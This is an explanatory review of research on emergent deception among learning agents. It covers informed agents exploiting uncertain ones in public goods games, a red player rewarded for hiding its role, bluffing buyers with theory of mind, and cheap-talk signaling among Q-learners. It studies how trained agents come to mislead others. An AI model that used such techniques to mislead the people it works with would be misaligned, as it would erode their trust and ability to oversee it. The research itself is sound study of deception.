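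Piazza and Behzadan tested a selfish agent that had trained before the defence was in place. An agent trained against the defence could learn to tell only lies that fit its next move, or to act as if its lies were true. Either way, it would have to give up some lies or some of the cells it was lying to get. Its messages would no longer be cheap talk in the strict sense, because a false report would restrict what the agent could do next.

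## How do agents exploit what others do not know?

The selfish agent in the coverage task could lie because nobody else knew which cells it had visited. But its teammates' policies were frozen, so they could not learn to distrust it. A receiver that can still learn may ignore messages, discount them or check them against later events. Researchers have tested such receivers in a public goods game with messages, in a hidden-role game without them, and in a simulated shop where a buyer's choices reveal what it likes.

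### A public good of uncertain value

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Cooperation and Deception in Public Good Games*, trained agents on a game in which each player has 4 coins and either contributes them all to a common pot or keeps them. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and divides it equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed:

uᵢ = (f/n) Σⱼ cⱼ I(aⱼ) + cᵢ (1 − I(aᵢ))

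Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, cⱼ is player j's coins, and I(aⱼ) is 1 if player j contributes and 0 if not. With two players, contributing costs 4 coins and returns 2f to each player, so the contributor's net gain is 2f − 4. The factor f is 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, which makes the net gain −3, −1, 1 or 3 coins. The partner always gains 2f, so each player wants the other to contribute at every factor but should contribute itself only when f is above 2.

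A sender with these payoffs is like the one in the earlier two-state game that always wanted act 1. Signaling theory predicts that, at equilibrium, the receiver will do no better or worse with the sender's messages than without them.

In the main experiment, one agent saw f exactly and the other saw it with random noise (σ = 2), which is large because the factors span only 3. Before both acted, the informed agent sent the uncertain one a discrete symbol. Each agent learned independently with REINFORCE for 500 epochs. The table shows how often each contributed, averaged over 80 runs. The last row, calculated from those rates, shows how many coins per game an agent gained from its own choices, compared with never contributing. An agent that always chose correctly would gain 1.

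| Factor f | Value of contributing | Informed agent, sending | Uncertain agent, no messages | Uncertain agent, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | 9% | 17% | 95% |
| 1.5 | −1 | 17% | 36% | 96% |
| 2.5 | +1 | 89% | 61% | 97% |
| 3.5 | +3 | 90% | 80% | 97% |
| Gain from own choices | | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Without messages, the uncertain agent did about as well as it could. Its best strategy was to contribute when its noisy reading of the factor was above 2, which earns roughly half a coin per game with this much noise. With messages, it contributed almost every time. This gained it 0.36 coins per game at a factor of 2.5 and 0.51 at 3.5, but lost it 0.60 at 1.5 and 2.34 at 0.5. Averaged over the four factors, the messages reduced its earnings by 0.52 coins per game, nearly everything it had earned without them.

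Counting what each agent received from the other, the uncertain agent's average payoff fell from about 7.5 coins to 6.9, while the informed agent's rose from 7.5 to 8.7. Their joint payoff rose from 15.0 to 15.5, because any contribution at a factor above 1 creates more coins than it uses. A researcher looking only at joint reward would conclude that the channel had worked.

Orzan and colleagues say that communication helped the uncertain agent recover the best strategy at the two higher factors. The agent did contribute more there, but it contributed just as often when it should have kept its coins. An agent that couldn't see the factor and always contributed would have done nearly the same.

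### Why did it keep listening?

The uncertain agent was still learning, so its losses should have taught it to ignore the channel. The pressure to stop contributing was even stronger than it would have been with rewards in coins, because the researchers divided each reward by the most an agent could earn at that factor. That maximum is 5 coins at the lowest factor and 14 at the highest, so the rescaling shrank the gains more than the losses. In the rescaled units, an agent that always contributed earned 0.11 less per game than one that never did.

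A likely explanation is that training rewarded the agent for reacting to messages. Orzan and colleagues added terms to the training objective that favour informative senders and responsive receivers, based on those that Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues had designed for agents with a shared reward. The receiver's term, which training minimises, is

L = − Σₐ | π(a | o, m) − π(a | o, 0) |

This compares the receiver's action probabilities after message m with its probabilities after a blank message, given the same observation o. The sum can be at most 2. An agent that contributes 96% of the time after any symbol, and never after a blank, reaches 1.92 without needing to distinguish between symbols. The informed agent always sent a symbol, so the receiver never got a blank during play, and how it would have responded to one had no effect on its coins.

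The listening term can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that kept its coins after every symbol and contributed after a blank would score just as well. The sender may have made contributing after a symbol more likely, since it earned 2f from each contribution and so had reason to repeat whichever symbols the receiver answered by contributing. The receiver's bonus for reacting could then have maintained that response. Nobody has tested this explanation, but training the same agents without the listening term would test it directly.

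Another result from the same study suggests that the channel affected behaviour for reasons unrelated to information. When both agents saw f exactly, a message couldn't tell either of them anything new about it. Adding messages still raised contributions from 2% to 32% at a factor of 1.5, and cut them from 100% to 95% at a factor of 3.5. Even if the agents were announcing their moves, this wouldn't have changed either agent's best choice, which in this game doesn't depend on what its partner does.

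The informed agent clearly exploited the uncertain one, which ended up worse off than it did without a communication channel. It is less clear whether the informed agent deceived the uncertain one. Orzan and colleagues point out that the informed agent's symbols didn't match its own actions (low speaker consistency), but this only means that symbols and actions were unrelated. The uncertain agent contributed so consistently that the messages could account for at most 0.23 bits of its behaviour. A message can be false only if some code gives it a meaning, and the contribution rates don't show that these agents ever had one.

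### Does it help to model the uncertainty?

In some runs, the uncertain agent kept a record of all its noisy readings and fitted a mixture of bell curves to them. For each new reading, its network received the probability that the reading came from each curve. With messages, this agent contributed 47% of the time at a factor of 0.5 and 85% at 3.5, compared with 36% and 84% without messages. Listening reduced its earnings by only 0.08 coins per game, instead of 0.52 without the fitted curves.

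Orzan and colleagues argue that modelling makes an agent harder to deceive by giving it more information. But when there were no messages, the agent with the model gained 0.40 coins and the plain agent gained 0.54, so the model didn't seem to improve the agent's estimate of f. It may instead have made the agent less dependent on the messages.

With three players, the model had the opposite effect. One agent knew f and sent messages to two that didn't. At a factor of 0.5, where contributing now cost 3.33 coins, the uncertain agents contributed 54% of the time without the model and 77% with it. Across all six factors, each of them lost 0.06 coins per game by listening without the model and 0.20 with it. These runs are weaker evidence, because even the informed agent hadn't learned the game well. Without messages, it contributed only 67% of the time at the highest factor, where contributing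 was clearly best.

Orzan and colleagues found that letting a pair of agents message each other helped when both were uncertain, though the noise was much lower here (σ = 0.5). At a factor of 1.5, messages raised contributions from 20% to 54% without the model and from 16% to 65% with it. Contributing at that factor costs an agent 1 coin and gives its partner 3, so both do better if both contribute. Averaged over all four factors, though, messages alone raised each agent's payoff by only 0.05 coins, while agents that also had the model gained 0.42.

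Better information does not explain all of this. At a factor of 1.5, an agent that knew f and cared only about its own coins would keep them. The uncertain pairs contributed more often than fully informed pairs, even when the informed pairs could also talk. Orzan and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The listening term may have had an effect here too, though it would have pushed the agents towards an outcome that benefited them both.

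The journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2025), repeats the finding that informed agents learn to deceive and exploit uncertain ones. In *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, the same group studies the game with agents that have different attitudes to risk.

Another follow-up, *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024), removed messages and tested reputation among ten agents that met in pairs. Noise alone cut contributions at a factor of 3.5 from 98% to 40%. When each agent could see whether its partner had a good or bad reputation, contributions at that factor recovered to 65%. Agents earned a good reputation by contributing with reputable partners and refusing to contribute with disreputable ones.

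This version of reputation would leave a large gap as a defence against a lying sender. It depends on what an agent does, not on what it sends, and it doesn't change when f is below 1. An informed agent could encourage a partner to contribute when f is 0.5, keep its own coins and lose no reputation, in the same case where the uncertain agent lost most.

### Paying a player to hide its role

The agents' rewards in the public goods game included no bonus for misleading others. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, compared agents with such a bonus to agents without one. Their game, Rescue the General, has six soldiers on a map. Four are blue and try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One is red and has to find and kill the general. The last is green, earns points by harvesting trees, and has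 no stake in what happens to the general.

Each player sees only a few tiles around it, and only red can see which team another player is on, so blue has to cooperate with teammates it can't identify. Players have no message channel and can only move and shoot, so their actions are the only evidence of their roles. The researchers also designed a vote to remove suspects, but left it out because the agents never learned to use it effectively.

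Red earned 10 points for killing the general, −10 if blue rescued him and 5 if time ran out. In one group of four training runs, that was its only reward. In another four, it also received a bonus of −log ρ for each action a, where

ρ = π_red(a) / Σ_z π_z(a) P(z)

P(z) is red's estimate of the probability an observer assigns to red having role z. π_z(a) is red's estimate of the probability that observer assigns to a player with role z taking action a in the same position. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, it multiplies its probability that the player is red by ρ.

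Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is blue with probability 60%, green with 20% and red with 20%. The soldier fires in a direction that a red player would choose 60% of the time and a blue or green player 10% of the time. Then ρ is 3, the observer's probability of red rises to 60%, and a red soldier's bonus is −1.10. If the soldier instead harvests a tree, which a red or blue player would do 5% of the time and a green player 50%, ρ is 0.36, the probability of red falls to 7%, and the bonus is 1.03. If the observer already knows the soldier's role, its belief doesn't change, so ρ is 1 and the bonus is 0.

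Red earns a bonus for making the truth less probable to whoever is watching. This is close to Skyrms's test for a misleading message, with a role in place of the state and an action in place of the message. A separate network learned to estimate the other players' beliefs, using data from those players that was available only in training. Aitchison and colleagues kept the bonus to about a quarter of red's reward.

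The bonus made blue's beliefs less accurate, as intended, though the size of the effect is uncertain. By the end of training, blue gave the true roles an average probability of 0.62 when red had the bonus and 0.71 when it didn't. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player using only the number of players on each team would average 0.66, and conclude that red's deception left blue worse informed than if it had seen nothing. But the margins of error are 0.08 and 0.07 respectively, so the two ranges overlap and both include 0.66.

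Red's average score improved from −8.71 to −7.21. If every game had ended in a rescue or a killing, red's share of wins would have risen from about 6% to 14%. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the deceptive red players but ended up doing just as well.

### What did the players learn without the bonus?

Aitchison and colleagues also calculated the bonus that players would have received in the runs where nobody was rewarded for deception. In these runs, red didn't learn to hide its role. They suggest that hiding was either less useful than they had expected or too hard to learn. Both explanations seem plausible. Red lost most of its games even when it learned to hide, so the reward for winning gave it little reason to hide. Because it rarely won, it also had few successes to learn from. The bonus made learning easier because red received it for individual actions, long before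 the game was decided.

Green unexpectedly became steadily more deceptive without any reward for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that as red learned to pass for green, green had to avoid looking green to survive attacks by blue. That would explain only the runs in which red had the bonus, since red didn't learn to hide without it. If green also hid its role in the other runs, a simpler reason could be that blue shot at anyone who didn't look like a teammate.

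Green's behaviour is a better candidate than red's for deception that emerges from the game, but it only partly fits the definition. Green misled blue about its role and benefited by staying alive, but blue may not have lost anything. Green has no interest in the general, so blue gains little by shooting green, although it might waste time trying to cooperate with green.

Other work on hidden roles differs in whether it rewards concealment. Strouse and colleagues (2018) trained agents with an extra reward term based on how much their behaviour revealed about their goals, and used it to encourage hiding in competition and openness in cooperation. Serrino and colleagues (2019) didn't explicitly encourage deception in their agents for Avalon, a board game of secret allegiances. The agents worked out the other players' roles by combining deduction with an algorithm that reduces regret over past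 choices. Brandizzi and colleagues (2021) gave agents a communication channel in the party game Werewolf and studied whether learned messages improved the teams' play. Rescue the General is mainly valuable because it trains the same player with and without the deception bonus, which isolates the effect of rewarding deception more neatly than these other designs do.

### A buyer that anticipates the seller

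The buyer and seller in the last of these studies earn nothing for hiding or revealing information, but their rewards still lead to deception. They already have an accurate model of how each other thinks, which the other agents had to learn. The workshop paper *Emergent deception and skepticism via theory of mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues) introduced the game, and *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the full analysis.

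A shop has an apple at one end and an orange at the other. A buyer walks to one of them, eats it and earns the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but doesn't know what either fruit is worth to the buyer. The seller then sets prices for a second apple and a second orange. The buyer buys one and earns its value minus the price, and the seller earns the price. The two values always add up to 10, and so do the two distances and the two prices.

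The agents differ in how many steps they reason about each other, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Each assumes the other reasons one step less than it does.

| Level | Agent | Assumes it faces | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Buyer | Nobody | Picks the better fruit each time |
| 0 | Seller | Level −1 buyer | Takes the first choice as an honest sign of preference |
| 1 | Buyer | Level 0 seller | Sometimes picks the fruit it likes less, to lower a price |
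| 2 | Seller | Level 1 buyer | Discounts choices that could be bluffs |
| 3 | Buyer | Level 2 seller | Behaves much like level 1, with a few small extra bluffs |

Because the values and distances each add up to 10, the level −1 buyer picks the apple whenever its value to the buyer exceeds its distance. (This ignores some randomness in how the study's buyers choose.) If the buyer walks 8 steps to an apple, the level 0 seller infers that the buyer values it at 8 or more and charges just under 8.

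Suppose a buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, with the apple 1 step away and the orange 9. If it honestly walks to the orange, it gains 0.5, but the seller then charges nearly 9 for the next orange, so the buyer gains only about another 0.5. If it eats the apple first, it loses 0.5, but the seller has little reason to think it prefers oranges and prices the two fruits about equally. The buyer then gets an orange for about 5 and gains 4.5, for a total of 4 instead of 1.

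The level 1 buyer works out what to pick by simulating the seller. When the apple is very close, the buyer picks it regardless of preference. The buyer also bluffs when the apple is 7 steps away. It starts to favour the apple only when it values apples at about 7.5, so the seller underestimates how much it likes them.

The buyer's choices aren't cheap talk, because a buyer who bluffs has to eat the fruit it likes less. The level 2 seller takes this into account when setting prices. When the apple is 1 step away, the seller predicts that every level 1 buyer will pick it, so it ignores the choice and charges the same for both fruits. As the apple gets further away, bluffing becomes less worthwhile, and the seller lets the choice affect the price, but less than the distance alone would justify. Once the apple is further away than the orange, choosing it is very strong evidence that the buyer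 likes apples.

Scepticism keeps the seller from drawing false conclusions, but it can't recover the information an honest buyer would have revealed. In the example with the close apple, the level 2 seller still charges only 5 for the orange because it can't tell which buyers would have paid 9. The buyer still benefits from this uninformative outcome.

The level 3 buyer tries to get round this scepticism, but it can mislead the seller further only in a few cases, mostly when the two fruits are about equally far away. It still has to bluff where the level 1 buyer would, because the sceptical seller would otherwise charge it a high price for the fruit it prefers. Alon and colleagues suggest that in games like this the benefit of reasoning more deeply levels off.

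The researchers present the result as deception from reward maximisation alone, which is accurate in the sense that neither agent's reward includes a term for information. But they computed each agent's behaviour from a complete model of the agent one level below it, including that agent's rewards and how it updates its beliefs, rather than having the agents learn by trial and error. The level 1 buyer can therefore predict exactly how its choice will change the seller's price, as the selfish agent could when it trained on gradients that ran through its frozen teammates. The number of planning problems to solve grows exponentially with the level of reasoning, so learning agents are unlikely to reach high levels by exact computation.

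### When suspicion is a mistake

An agent that assumes the other agent reasons exactly one step less than it does can overestimate or underestimate the other's reasoning. A level 2 seller that meets an honest level −1 buyer ignores reliable evidence. Alon and colleagues report that in a related repeated game, agents that overestimated each other's depth of reasoning stopped trusting each other and lost reward.

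An agent can't correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does, since that would mean modelling itself from outside. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, propose that it can still notice that something is wrong. Their agent compares the opponent's behaviour with what it would expect from every opponent it can model. If none fits, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy, such as quitting the game even when that reduces its reward.

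Alon and colleagues tested their mechanism for detecting deception in a repeated game where one player offers to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing, and in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. In both, the mechanism led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation by deeper reasoners. The less sophisticated agent never works out how it is being deceived, but its threat to refuse deters the deeper reasoner. They note that the mechanism could detect deception where there is none if it is too sensitive.

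The uncertain agent in the public goods game had enough evidence for a check of this kind. Whenever it contributed, its payoff revealed f exactly, because each combination of f and the partner's choice returns a different number of coins. A return of 1, for example, could only mean that f was 0.5 and the informed agent had kept its coins. But the agent's network received only the current reading and symbol, with no record of what earlier symbols had led to. It could learn to distrust the symbols only through slow changes to its weights, while the listening term rewarded it for continuing to react to them.

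## Do learning algorithms settle where the theory says they will?

Signaling theory makes exact predictions only for particular games, and experiments so far have mostly changed those games. Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the line with a circle, and Orzan and colleagues rewarded the receiver for reacting to messages. Three other studies kept the theorists' games but used much simpler learners. Garrido-Merchán writes that game theory's results on cheap talk settle questions that practitioners otherwise answer by experiment. That holds fairly well when the sender and receiver learn at the same speed, but not when the receiver keeps up with every change in the sender's code.

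### Two learners on the line

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained two independent learners on Crawford and Sobel's game. The state is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 with equal probability. The sender has six messages, and the receiver can answer with any of eleven numbers from 0 to 1. As before, the receiver loses the square of its distance from the state, and the sender wants an answer above the state by the bias *b*.

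There are no neural networks here. The sender keeps a table with an estimate Q of the reward for each message in each state, and the receiver keeps one for each answer to each message. After every play, each agent updates the entry it used:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

Here r is the reward the agent just received and α, the learning rate, is 0.1. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls exploration. If two messages differ by 0.01 in estimated reward, a sender with τ = 0.1 picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and one with τ = 0.001 almost always does. The temperature started at 0.1 and halved about every 139,000 plays.

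The agents did not remember earlier plays, so they could not punish lies. Condorelli and Furlan designed them this way to imitate a large population of strangers. They ran 1,000 simulations at each bias, with up to 10 million plays in each, and ended a run early once both policies had nearly stopped changing. They measured the mutual information between state and message, scaled so that 1 means the messages reveal the state.

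With six states, the equilibria are easy to calculate. If the sender uses one message for a group of p neighbouring states and another for the next q states, the receiver answers each message with the middle of its group. The point halfway between the two answers lies 0.05(q − p + 2) above the highest state in the lower group, so the sender won't exaggerate in that state as long as b is no larger than this distance. The table gives the most informative code that satisfies this condition.

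| Bias b | States that share a message | Information (bits) | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | None | 2.58 | 0 |
| 0.10–0.15 | 0 / 0.2–0.4 / 0.6–1 | 1.46 | 0.017 |
| 0.15–0.20 | 0–0.2 / 0.4–1 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| 0.20–0.30 | 0 / 0.2–1 | 0.65 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.30 | All | 0 | 0.117 |

The learners mostly reached an equilibrium, and shared less information as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on the most informative equilibrium or the next one down. They tended to drop down just before the bias reached a limit in the table, where the sender barely prefers the better code. At a bias of 0.375, the most common outcome was babbling.

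When the bias was below 0.1, the learners did worse than they could have. Full honesty is an equilibrium in that range because the number of states is small, but the learners reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. By about 0.05, they were already using the three-group code, which in theory is needed only above 0.1.

Exploration probably explains much of this. Suppose the sender tells the truth 80% of the time and otherwise picks a message at random. The receiver should then move its answers towards the middle, answering 0.74 to the message for 0.8 and 0.9 to the message for 1. With a bias of 0.05, a sender in state 0.8 wants the answer 0.85, so it does better by sending the message for 1. In this simplified version, the sender in that state gains by lying whenever more than one message in eight is random. Honesty becomes an equilibrium again as exploration fades, but by then the agents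 may have settled on a coarser code, which is also an equilibrium.

These results were robust. Condorelli and Furlan tried nine combinations of learning rate and temperature decay, and found that more exploration brought the agents closer to the best equilibrium. Giving the sender nine messages slowed learning without changing the outcome. With only three, the agents tended to settle on the most informative code that three messages allow. Changing the number of states or the loss function made little difference. People playing this game, by contrast, usually share more information than the most informative equilibrium predicts.

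### A receiver that did worse than with no messages

In one variation, low states were more common than high ones (the probability fell steadily from 6/21 for state 0 to 1/21 for state 1). The receiver then earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, which no equilibrium allows, while the sender earned more than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say the sender seems able to manipulate the receiver. They have no convincing explanation, but suggest that the receiver may have had several equally good responses to a message.

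Ties could explain the sender's gain but not the receiver's loss, since tied answers earn the receiver the same reward. A small mistake by the receiver could explain both. The average state in this version is 1/3, so the best answer without information is 0.3. Answering 0.4 instead lowers the receiver's average reward by only 0.003 per play but raises that of a sender with a bias of 0.2 by about 0.037. The receiver's drop is hard to detect because the loss on a single play can be a hundred times larger. If this is what happened, the receiver's learning was too imprecise to correct the mistake. Longer exploration would test this, because the mistake should then shrink.

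### A receiver that always knows the code

In a 2026 analysis of the same game, the sender again learns from a table of estimates, but the receiver no longer learns. The receiver always knows how often the sender uses each message in each state, and it answers each message with the average of the states in which the sender sends it.

The sender also never stops exploring. Its temperature falls to a small minimum, and it picks a message completely at random once in every 1,000 plays. The simulations used 21 states, 21 messages and a learning rate of 0.05 for the sender.

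With no bias, the agents always learned to communicate. In 1,000 runs that started from babbling, messages removed between 98.0% and 99.5% of the loss the receiver would have had without them. In 1,000 runs that started from perfect honesty, they removed between 98.5% and 99.7%. No run ended with a perfect code, because early exploration made senders exaggerate near the ends of the scale, as in the example with random messages. The researchers also proved a lower limit on how much information the messages carry, which approaches a perfect score as the number of states grows.

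The results change when the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 with 21 states. Another of their theorems shows that the sender's policy can settle only very close to an equilibrium. They also prove that above this threshold, the probability of that happening is zero, so the sender keeps changing its messages forever.

The proof depends on idle messages. At equilibrium, a biased sender groups states together, so it has more messages than groups. If it leaves a message idle, the receiver gets that message only by chance, from any state, and answers with the average state, 0.5. There is always some state in which the biased sender prefers an answer near 0.5, so it starts to use the idle message there.

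The sender could instead use its spare messages by spreading one group of states over several of them, but this is unstable too. If the sender happens to use one of those messages slightly more often in the group's lower states, the receiver lowers its answer to that message. The sender then prefers that message even more in the lower states and avoids it in the higher ones, so the group splits.

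### How one message goes round

The six-state game shows how this produces a cycle. In this example, the bias is 0.175, the best equilibrium has two groups, and the receiver corrects its answers only after the sender has switched. The sender starts with separate messages for states 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and one shared message for 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The receiver answers the shared message with 0.8 and would answer either of the two unused messages with 0.5.

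In state 0, the sender wants the answer 0.175, so it switches to the message that used to mean 0.2. In state 0.2 it wants 0.375, so it switches to the message for 0.4. In state 0.4 it wants 0.575, and the nearest answer it can get is 0.5, from an unused message. In the three highest states it keeps its current messages. The receiver then corrects its answers, which gives the sender the same reasons to switch again. The table follows one message from when the sender first uses it.

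| Round | State in which the sender uses the message | Receiver's answer at first | Answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | None, except at random | 0 | 0.5 |

After round 4, the message is idle and the sender can use it again in state 0.4. The researchers call this pattern an escalator. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, every run ended in such a cycle, with one or more stable groups at the top of the scale and rotating messages below.

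The messages stay informative because the sender moves them in order, so different low states rarely share a message for long. In the example, the code carries 1.79 bits after every switch, compared with 0.92 bits at the best equilibrium. Once the receiver has corrected its answers, it loses 0.013 on average and the sender loses 0.044, whereas they would lose 0.037 and 0.067 at the best equilibrium. In the researchers' simulations, both agents also did better on average than at the best equilibrium.

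Play never settled in Noukhovitch and colleagues' circle game either, or in Wagner's game with completely opposed interests. The cycle on the line depends on the receiver forgetting what an abandoned message used to mean, which lets the sender use it again.

### Why one pair settles and the other doesn't

The theorem's threshold for six states is a bias of 0.1, and honesty stops being an equilibrium for Condorelli and Furlan's agents at the same bias. Their learners still settled on honesty at biases above 0.1, so the disagreement with the theory comes from how the agents learn.

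One difference is that Condorelli and Furlan's receiver learned at the same rate as the sender, one play at a time, whereas the receiver in the 2026 analysis knew the sender's current policy. The researchers show that the 2026 results also hold for a receiver that learns, provided that its learning becomes much faster than the sender's.

Exploration seems to matter more. When the temperature falls towards zero, a sender stops trying messages that seem worse, and the receiver never updates its answers to messages it doesn't get. In the two-group equilibrium at a bias of 0.175, the receiver answers 0.1 or 0.7, and the sender would have reason to use an idle message if the receiver answered it with 0.5. Condorelli and Furlan found that receivers ended up answering idle messages in ways that gave the sender no reason to use them. Since nothing changed those answers later, the code could last.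 One random message in 1,000 plays is enough to reset those answers to 0.5, and the sender then starts changing its messages again.

Fading exploration also makes the agents likely to stop changing whether or not they have reached an equilibrium, so their stopping isn't strong evidence for the theory. The better evidence is that they usually stopped at an equilibrium, and often at one of the most informative ones.

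A slower decline in exploration moved Condorelli and Furlan's agents towards the best equilibrium. In the other study, where the sender faced a fully informed receiver, it nearly always led to perfect honesty when there was no bias, but eventually reduced the sender's reward when there was one. A designer who doesn't know whether the agents' interests conflict therefore can't tell which schedule is better.

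### How long can the receiver be misled?

In the 2026 analysis, the receiver is never misled on average because it always knows the current code. The sender in state 0 still benefits from using the message for 0.2. If the sender uses that message equally in both states, the receiver's answer falls only to 0.1, which is better for the sender in state 0 than an answer of 0. In state 0.2, an answer of 0.1 is too low for the sender, so it moves on to the next message.

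If the receiver lags by one round, as in the table, the sender does deceive it briefly. A receiver that still takes the message to mean 0.2 answers 0.2 in state 0, which benefits the sender and gives the receiver a loss of 0.04. Before each correction, the receiver's average loss over all six states is 0.028, which is higher than its loss when up to date (0.013) but lower than its loss at the best equilibrium (0.037) or with no messages (0.117). A receiver can therefore do better when it is misled briefly and often than when it relies on a stable but less informative code.

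A slower receiver might do much worse. The researchers expect, though they didn't test it, that a sender learning against outdated answers would overcorrect, and that its messages could become more extreme or collapse into babbling. They also suggest that a patient receiver could give bad answers to messages it wants the sender to avoid, until the sender adopted the receiver's preferred code.

Condorelli and Furlan's agents risk getting stuck on a poor answer when exploration ends. Suppose a receiver has learned that a message means 0.4 and has stopped exploring, so it always gives the answer with the highest estimated payoff. The sender then starts to send the message only in state 0. Under their update rule, the receiver's estimated payoffs for answers near 0.4 fall quickly, and after about a dozen messages it settles on 0.2. The loss from this answer is 0.04, exactly what the receiver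 had already estimated, so its estimate doesn't change. It still estimates a loss of 0.09 for answering 0.1 and 0.16 for answering 0. Both answers would now do better than 0.2, but the receiver never tries them.

This receiver is still updating its estimates, yet it corrects only half of its error and stays misled as long as the sender keeps sending the message. The sender also gets nearly its ideal answer, which is 0.175 in state 0. Condorelli and Furlan reduced both agents' exploration together, so their sender had little chance to exploit this. A sender that kept exploring after its receiver had stopped would be much more dangerous, even though neither agent would be strictly frozen.

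### Signals of need

In the last of the three studies, *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) trained Q-learning agents on the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to explain honest begging between relatives. A donor has water, and a beneficiary may be thirsty. The beneficiary can send a signal that reduces its own chance of survival, and the donor then gives or keeps the water.

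A donor that keeps the water survives for certain, and one that gives it away survives with probability U. A beneficiary that gets the water survives, unless signaling lowers its chances. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that isn't thirsty survives with probability V. Each agent's reward is its own survival plus r times the other's, where r measures how closely they are related. The beneficiary always wants the water, but the donor may want to give it only to a thirsty relative, so a beneficiary that isn't thirsty could gain by signaling that it is.

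Maynard Smith showed that honest signaling can be evolutionarily stable if signaling reduces the signaler's fitness enough. Later work found another stable outcome, in which the beneficiary never signals and the donor always gives.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave the beneficiary three choices: no signal, a weak one that took away 0.25 of its survival, or a strong one that took away 0.75. In each of 1,000 simulations per case, the agents played 500 rounds, choosing at random in the first 50. The researchers recorded which strategies the agents learned but didn't measure information. The table shows the results for a learning rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 0.1, which gives little weight to later rounds.

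| r | V | U | Donor's best act | Donors that always chose it | Beneficiaries that never signaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Keep | 97.1% | 83.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Give | 94.6% | 46.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Give | 48.2% | 82.4% |

The agents didn't learn honest signaling in any of the three cases. The most common outcome was silence, with the donor giving or keeping the water depending on r, U and V. In the second case, more than half the beneficiaries learned to signal at least some of the time, but the donors nearly always gave them the water, so the signals gained them nothing. These signals look like a result of incomplete learning rather than deception. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that the beneficiary's estimates for a weak signal and for silence were sometimes very close.

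Their results don't support the strong conclusion that the game gives no incentive for honest signaling. In each simulation the beneficiary was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so it had no changing need to report. The donor's best action was also the same whether or not the beneficiary was thirsty, so even a perfectly honest signal would have been useless to it. In the second case, for example, giving yields the donor a payoff of 1.7 in either condition, while keeping yields at most 1.08. As they describe the algorithm, each agent based its choice on what both had done in the previous round, so the donor's table had no entry for the current signal.

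Their theoretical argument has a similar gap. They compare the beneficiary's payoff with and without a signal while holding the donor's act fixed, so a costly signal always lowers it. But the reason to signal is to change the donor's act. The argument shows that signaling is pointless when the donor ignores signals, which is the stable outcome that Maynard Smith's original analysis left out, but it doesn't rule out the honest outcome.

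Honest signaling can help the donor only if r is between 1 − U and (1 − U)/(1 − V), the range in which the donor wants to give water to a thirsty beneficiary but not to others. With the survival chances from the third case, that range is 0.05 to 0.2. At r = 0.1, giving water only after a weak signal would be the donor's best choice whether or not the beneficiary was thirsty. A thirsty beneficiary would gain by signaling, and one that wasn't thirsty would earn 0.845 by begging falsely and 0.85 by staying silent. Honesty would therefore be an equilibrium, but the margin is so small that learners might well miss it. An experiment could use these values, change the beneficiary's need from round to round and let the donor respond to the current signal. It would show whether Q-learners find honest begging, learn to beg falsely, or still fall silent.

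## Do evolved robots and trained agents deceive under the same conditions?

The Q-learning experiment on the Sir Philip Sidney game gave honest signaling between relatives little chance to appear. Experiments with evolved robots tested the effect of relatedness more directly. Researchers bred these robots over hundreds of generations by copying the controllers of the most successful ones with small random changes, and the robots didn't learn during their lives. Misleading signals evolved when unrelated robots competed as individuals, but not when the robots shared genes or rewards.

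### Robots that competed for food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost a point for every 50 milliseconds at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light did not directly lower a robot's score, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

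A small neural network with 30 initially random weights controlled each robot. Different weights controlled the light and movement, so signaling and responding could evolve separately. In each of 500 generations, the researchers selected a fifth of the 1,000 robots as parents and mixed and mutated their weights to produce the next generation.

They varied whether a colony contained ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and whether the parents were the best individuals or robots from the best colonies. They evolved 20 populations in each of the four combinations, plus control populations with the blue lights disabled.

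| Robots in a colony | Selection of parents | Colony performance with lights, compared with no lights | Where robots tended to use the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Higher | Near food in 12 populations, near poison in 8 |
| Clones | Best individuals | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Higher | Near food or near poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Lower | Far from food |

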